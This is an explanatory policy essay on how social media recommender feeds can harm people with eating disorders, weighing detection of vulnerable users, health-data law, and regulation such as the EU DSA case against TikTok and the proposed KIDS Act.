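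This is a serious argument for detection. In this example, a universal limit does better only if each unaffected person loses less than about 0.004 units. If they each lose 0.002, it produces 18,040 units, compared with 15,902 for the targeted limit. Seeing slightly fewer videos on the same subject might well be that small a loss, and some people without an eating disorder would welcome the change. In Meta's study of teenagers, most of the material about bodies and eating went to those who didn't often feel bad about their bodies. But a universal limit strict enough to protect the most vulnerable people would probably bother many others.

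Detection can also reach people who don't ask for help, and adapt as their risk changes. Several of the professionals and people with lived experience who spoke to Shrestha and colleagues wanted software to look for worrying patterns of use. A feed that has learned to send someone diet videos late at night already uses information about their vulnerabilities. It seems odd to let a company use that information to hold people's attention but not to protect them.

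The case for identifying vulnerable users is much weaker when the response is severe. Suppose a platform blocks recovery communities for everyone it flags. Some people with eating disorders would benefit, because recovery posts can contain elements that reinforce the illness. If blocking helped 60% of people with eating disorders by 1 unit each but harmed the other 40% by 2 units each through lost support, the average effect would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 units. Among people who are ill, a perfect detector would then do more harm than an imperfect one, because it would flag all 20,000 instead of 16,000. The imperfect detector's 49,000 wrong flags would also do harm, because the platform would block some recovered people and relatives who come to these communities to help.

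Introducing people to recovery communities also carries some risk. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (2012), a study of the photo site Flickr, found that some users who promoted anorexia tried to win over members of recovery groups. A system that sends many people with active illness to these groups could make this more common, so moderators would need to prepare for it. Recommending treatment centres would carry less of this risk.

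A participant in Shrestha and colleagues' study suggested alerting a psychologist when someone searches for harmful content. If psychologists spent half an hour on each of the 65,000 flags, the work would take 32,500 hours, or about 20 full-time staff for a year, and three-quarters of that time would be spent on people without an eating disorder. A stricter detector might catch 40% of those affected and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. About 62% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 12,000 people with an eating disorder.

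The best use of a flag may be to decide which users to ask if they want a change. A flagged user could see a message offering less content about food and bodies, and someone flagged by mistake could dismiss it with one tap. If the platform also showed the message to some users at random, receiving it would reveal little about anyone's health. Nora would probably have declined the offer before her treatment, so the feed would still need a mild limit on repetition that applies whatever she answers.

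### Health data, stigma and advertising

A detector has to examine all one million users to find the 20,000. EU data protection law specially protects health data, which a company generally needs a person's explicit consent or a specific legal exemption to use. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In 2024, it applied the protection to online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies, even though customers may be buying for someone else. A company could therefore struggle to argue that its guess about Nora isn't health data just because the guess might be wrong.

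If the company needs a user's consent to detect vulnerability, detection becomes another protection for people who ask. It could still work for someone who agreed while she was well, but it wouldn't reach someone who has never thought of herself as ill.

CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) warns that a more flexible legal definition of vulnerability would push companies to infer more about people's health. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and has an interest in avoiding new duties, but the concern is reasonable. The Digital Fairness Act proposal partly addresses it by stating, in the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, that companies needn't process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. Although platforms already hold viewing records, a label such as "probable eating disorder" would create a new risk, because an employee could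 look it up, a hacker could publish it or a court could order the company to hand it over. Milton and Chancellor (2022), in *The Users Aren't Alright*, see detection as a possible starting point but call it ethically complicated, partly because of privacy and how long companies keep the data. They also ask whether weight-loss supplements should be eligible for recommendation at all, which a platform could decide for all users without inferring anything about them individually.

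The same label would be valuable to a company selling diet products, and advertisers have already been able to target people who engaged with pro-eating-disorder content. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from using health data to profile people for targeted advertising, and the new proposal would extend the ban to other businesses. But an advertiser might reach much the same people by targeting an interest in dieting, which doesn't mention health. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't contain one. A platform that wanted people to trust its detector could keep the risk score away from its advertising systems, delete it after a few weeks and let outside auditors check that it had done both.

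Nora is entitled to know that the platform has changed her feed, but an explanation that mentions eating disorders would wrongly suggest to 49,000 people that they might have one. It could also reveal a user's eating disorder to family members who share the tablet. The platform could instead describe the change, for example "You're seeing fewer similar videos about food", and offer a button to reverse it and a fuller explanation on request.

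*Informing Eating Disorder Support Through Lived Experience* (2025), written by people who have had eating disorders, argues that autonomy over treatment and daily life can help young people feel in control and make them less likely to turn to harmful ways of coping. Its recommendations are for clinicians, scientists and policymakers, and aren't specific to feeds. But if losing control is part of what drives someone's illness, a restriction they can't lift could make them worse, even if it removes harmful videos.

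### Who should set the rules?

The calculations above depend on judgements that engineers are poorly placed to make alone, such as how much harm a wrong flag does and whether losing a recovery group is worse than seeing a triggering post. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people a recommender system affects should help design it, and uses recovery from eating disorders as one example. The paper describes four levels at which people can take part. At the lowest, consultation, designers ask them for their opinions. At the next, involvement, they contribute more substantially to decisions. With participation they can guide the design and even set the agenda, and with co-production they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes.

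Most work on eating disorders and feeds has involved only limited participation. In the study of Twitter suggestions, clinicians labelled data and patients rated the results, but the researchers chose the goal and the formula. Shrestha and colleagues asked people what they wanted but did not build a system. Ekstrand and colleagues criticise projects that hold a single workshop to get reactions to a finished idea. They want participants to help decide which data the system uses, who can opt out, what counts as success and whether the platform needs a recommender for this purpose at all.

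A panel of clinicians and people with lived experience could start with a detector's table of right and wrong flags. They could decide which responses are acceptable when three flags in four are wrong, and which should require the user's agreement no matter how accurate the detector becomes. They could also read a sample of cases, with the users' consent, to see whom the software misses. The panel should include men, people with larger bodies, and people with bulimia or binge-eating disorder. It should also include some people who are currently ill but well enough to take part, since the rules would change their feeds most.

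Panel members won't always agree. Among the people with lived experience who spoke to Shrestha and colleagues, one wanted software to alert psychologists, while another was worried about AI in diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians may care more about preventing a relapse, and patients about keeping their online friends. A panel could handle some of these disagreements by making the mildest response the default and letting each user choose whether to have a stronger one.

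Ekstrand and colleagues argue for shared design but don't provide evidence that it produces safer feeds. They acknowledge that there are few examples to follow, that non-experts may struggle to interpret the measures, and that a company's need for revenue can conflict with sharing power. They expect the approach to start with small systems, and a recovery charity's own feed might be a good place to try it. On a large platform, much would depend on whether the panel could stop a launch. A panel with that power could, for example, respond to finding that the detector missed most men by keeping the software out of use until the company fixed the problem. The company could ignore the same finding from a panel that was only advisory.

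## What do regulators and courts ask of feeds?

A company can ignore an advisory panel more easily than a regulator that can fine it. Regulators and courts can make demands about a feed's content, its interface or its ranking. Rules on content cover which videos may appear, but do little about ordinary diet videos. Rules on the interface cover features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. They might help Nora stop watching sooner, but she would see the same videos until then. Only rules on ranking affect which permitted videos the software picks for her.

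### The EU's duties on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all three. The European Commission enforces its strictest duties, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains how two of these duties apply to repetitive feeds. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service, including how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. For Nora's feed, the platform would have to examine whether watching one diet video leads to a long run of them, and whether its safeguards interrupt the run.

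These platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. While the non-profiled version is on, platforms should stop collecting data to profile the user. If Nora watches diet videos during a bad week with profiling off, those videos shouldn't affect her feed when she turns profiling back on.

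But she would have to choose this option herself, and a feed that has no information about her can't select recovery videos from strangers to suit her. If it showed her whatever was popular, she might still get diet videos.

In the same guidelines, the EDPB says it can't rule out that showing someone particular content counts as an automated "decision" under EU data protection law if it can have serious consequences for them. If it does, Nora might have another way to challenge her feed, because that law gives people rights against significant decisions made by software alone.

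Article 28 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the over 60 pages of non-binding guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 on what that might mean. The guidelines recommend adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), they were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit input, and they recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on their feeds.

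### The preliminary finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, warns that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially that of "vulnerable adults and minors". The case therefore covers people like Nora as well as teenagers. Officials told Martin that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had taken this kind of enforcement action before.

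The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its recommender system may lead people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards don't work well enough. According to the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok's measures to diversify the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended". Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a request to see less of something. Officials added that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. These findings fit what people with eating disorders have said in interviews.

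Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including food diaries. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content. If the investigators had chosen rule-breaking videos, TikTok could have promised to remove more of them, but that wouldn't have addressed harm from repetition.

The Commission's investigators studied about 20,000 videos with help from mental health specialists and system designers, and also used TikTok's internal documents and data. At the rate TikTok delivered videos to participants in the data-donation study of recovery content, one person would receive 20,000 in three or four months. Whether 20,000 videos are enough depends on how the investigators chose them and what they compared them with. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't adjust their systems to pass. That is sensible,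 but it means outside researchers can't check the tests. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence.

The Commission says that TikTok needs to change the design of its feed, for example by relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, making controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would help Nora now, but a year before her treatment she would also have asked for diet videos, so she would have needed better safeguards against repetition.

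TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The Commission hasn't yet decided whether TikTok is in breach. TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators first. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

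The European Commission had already issued two other preliminary findings against TikTok that year. The first, in February, was mainly about the interface. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable endless scrolling over time and introduce effective screen-time breaks, although it also asked for changes to the recommender system. The second, in July, was about the protection of minors.

### What TikTok's own report measured

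As Isola describes it, TikTok's 2025 risk assessment accepted that repeatedly watching similar videos, which TikTok calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people's wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok rated this risk together with others, including social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how much Concentrated Content contributed to either rating.

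The evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but its measures against repetition apply to videos it leaves up. Suppose TikTok had raised the share of rule-breaking videos it removed from 70% to 95% while Nora still got 40 permitted diet videos a week. The evidence in the report would have looked better, but her feed would have been just as repetitive.

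Isola also points out that TikTok measured how many people used its tools, not what effect the tools had. On that measure, a popular tool that does nothing scores higher than a less popular one that works. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows, so outsiders have no limit to check it against.

### The proposed KIDS Act

Officials described the TikTok case as a "scene setter" for the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". Most news coverage focused on its age limits. Children under 13 couldn't have social media accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could use a limited, parent-supervised account for up to an hour a day, and teenagers could open their own from 15.

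Dreyer argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limits are only a small part of the proposal, whose more than 40 articles are mostly about how services are designed. Article 9, which covers the interface, would prohibit designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

Article 10 covers ranking. Martin reports that the Act would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement to recommend content to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text goes further. A minor's feed would have to give primary weight to what the minor asks for, and recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals would be off by default. Platforms couldn't use personal data from outside the service or recommend content that puts minors at risk, including when the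 risk comes from seeing it repeatedly.

The difference between the two descriptions could change what a teenager sees. In the original invented example, the diet video scored 0.84 and the recovery video 0.70. Suppose a 16-year-old had asked for recovery videos, and the platform added 0.01 to the score of any video that matched her request. The recovery video would score 0.71 and still rank below the diet video. The feed would no longer rely solely on engagement, but it would break a rule that stated preferences must carry the most weight.

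The design rules might also benefit adults. Galissaire explains that the rules would apply by default unless the platform had established that a user was over 18. Nora could therefore get the safer feed, though she might lose it once TikTok confirmed that she was over 18.

The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to it, and either could change Article 10. The Commission has been collecting comments on it (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. The idea has some support in Parliament, where a committee called in 2025 for a ban on engagement-based recommendations to minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

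### Australia, the UK and the US

*Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper published in May by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, argues that posts which may be harmless individually can do damage when people see many in succession. One of its examples is a platform that recommends pro-eating-disorder content, or posts about someone's relapse, to people who engage with recovery content. The paper acknowledges that relapse posts help some people and harm others, and warns that single solutions are often simplistic.

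The paper doesn't create new duties. Australia's existing Basic Online Safety Expectations already cover recommender systems, and suggest steps such as letting users opt out or making algorithms account for diversity. The regulator can require companies to report on what they have done. Separately, platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and the government has committed to a broader duty of care.

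The UK's rules focus on content, but platforms apply them through ranking. The Online Safety Act 2023 lists content that encourages eating disorders among the kinds most harmful to children. Under codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that took effect in July 2025, platforms whose recommender systems pose a significant risk should keep such content out of children's feeds and rank some other material lower, such as posts that stigmatise body types. The first measure could reduce explicit pro-eating-disorder content for a 15-year-old, if the software recognised it. It wouldn't cover most food diaries, and neither measure would apply to Nora, because she is an adult.

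American cases have focused more on product design. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Her lawyers criticised the algorithms, but the case centred on interface features such as endless scrolling, partly because US law largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. Such a verdict can compensate one person and make companies worry about similar claims, but it doesn't specify how a feed should rank videos.

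TikTok's settlement with Alabama seems to be at least partly about ranking. Commission officials said it "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### Do these rules restrict speech?

If a regulator makes a platform show fewer videos on a subject, the creators of those videos lose some of their audience, and they could include someone who talks frankly about recovery. Platforms may also have a free-speech claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform which arranges posts by its own standards is making expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

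European officials reply that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. Dreyer similarly argues that the KIDS Act mostly regulates features that work in much the same way whatever the videos are about. This is a good answer for some of the changes. A ban on using viewing time would affect gardening videos and diet videos alike, and people could still post and search for both.

This argument is less convincing for rules against harmful repetition. To apply one, somebody has to decide that ten videos about sadness are a problem and ten about gardening aren't. A limit on repeating any subject would avoid most of that judgement.

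### Is there enough evidence?

Most studies of feeds and eating disorders are small or can't separate cause from effect. TikTok could reasonably object to redesigning its main product on that evidence. However, the DSA requires companies to deal with foreseeable risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill. TikTok had also accepted in its own report that repetition may harm wellbeing.

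How much evidence a regulator should need depends on what it wants to do. If TikTok stopped using viewing time and nobody's health improved, it could reverse the change at a modest cost. Closing the accounts of everyone under 15 would cut some teenagers off from friends and support, so it should need better evidence. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had harmed one particular person, so its verdict doesn't show how often feeds harm people in general.

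### What would people lose?

Personalisation also helps young people. The *Youth Personalization Report* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, covers these benefits, including supportive and protective features, before the risks. A 16-year-old who is too embarrassed to type "eating disorder recovery" might find videos about it only because the software recommends them based on what she has watched. If the software couldn't use such implicit signals, she might get a blander feed and never see those videos.

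The eSafety Commissioner's paper says that recommender systems can help people find relevant, high-quality content, and Article 10 would still allow a feed based on what a teenager asks for. But very few people tell a platform what they want. For everyone else, the result would depend on what replaced viewing time as the basis for ranking, which could be anything from clinicians' recommendations to popularity. The Commission could ask platforms to test the replacement before giving it to every minor in the EU.

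People would also lose some privacy through age checks. Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have six months to find accounts held by under-15s, and would have to disable any account whose owner's age they couldn't establish. In its guidelines on the DSA, the EDPB says platforms should avoid age checks that clearly identify users, and shouldn't permanently store people's ages on the basis of Article 28 alone. Privacy matters particularly to someone who uses an anonymous account to talk about her illness.

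### Which rules require results?

A company can assess its risks, publish a report and add a button without improving anyone's feed. Only some of the rules require more than that:

| Rule | What it mainly concerns | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Content, interface and ranking | Process: it has properly assessed the risks |
| DSA, Article 35 | Content, interface and ranking | Outcome: its safeguards are effective, though the law sets no target |
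| DSA, feed without profiling | Ranking | Process: the option exists and works as it should |
| DSA, Article 28 | Content, interface and ranking, for minors | Outcome in broad terms: a high level of safety, with no set measure |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Ranking, for minors | Both: it uses the right signals and measures quality, safety and mental health |
| UK children's codes | Content, through ranking | Mostly process: it has taken the recommended steps |
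| Australia's expectations | Content and ranking | Process: it reports the steps it has taken |

The British approach gives companies more certainty. If they take the steps in Ofcom's codes, the law treats them as having met the duty. But a platform could follow the codes and still show children nearly as much harmful content as before. Under Article 35, the Commission can object to a safeguard that exists but doesn't work, as it has with TikTok's "not interested" button. However, a company may not know how much improvement is enough until the Commission objects.

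A regulator could define "effective" more precisely without measuring anyone's health. Suppose a test account watches one diet video to the end and gets 20 more among its next 100 recommendations, while an otherwise identical account that skipped the video gets 4. Watching the video therefore added 16. If a new safeguard cuts the first account's total to 12 and leaves the second at 4, it has halved the increase, from 16 to 8. The Commission could require a minimum reduction and keep the exact test secret. A company would then have to reduce repetition generally, because it wouldn't know which subjects the test would cover.

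That would still measure only exposure. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would also require platforms to include measures of mental-health outcomes when they evaluate their recommender systems. A company that could choose its own measure might pick one too broad to detect harm to people with eating disorders. Outside researchers could check its results if they had the data. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny.
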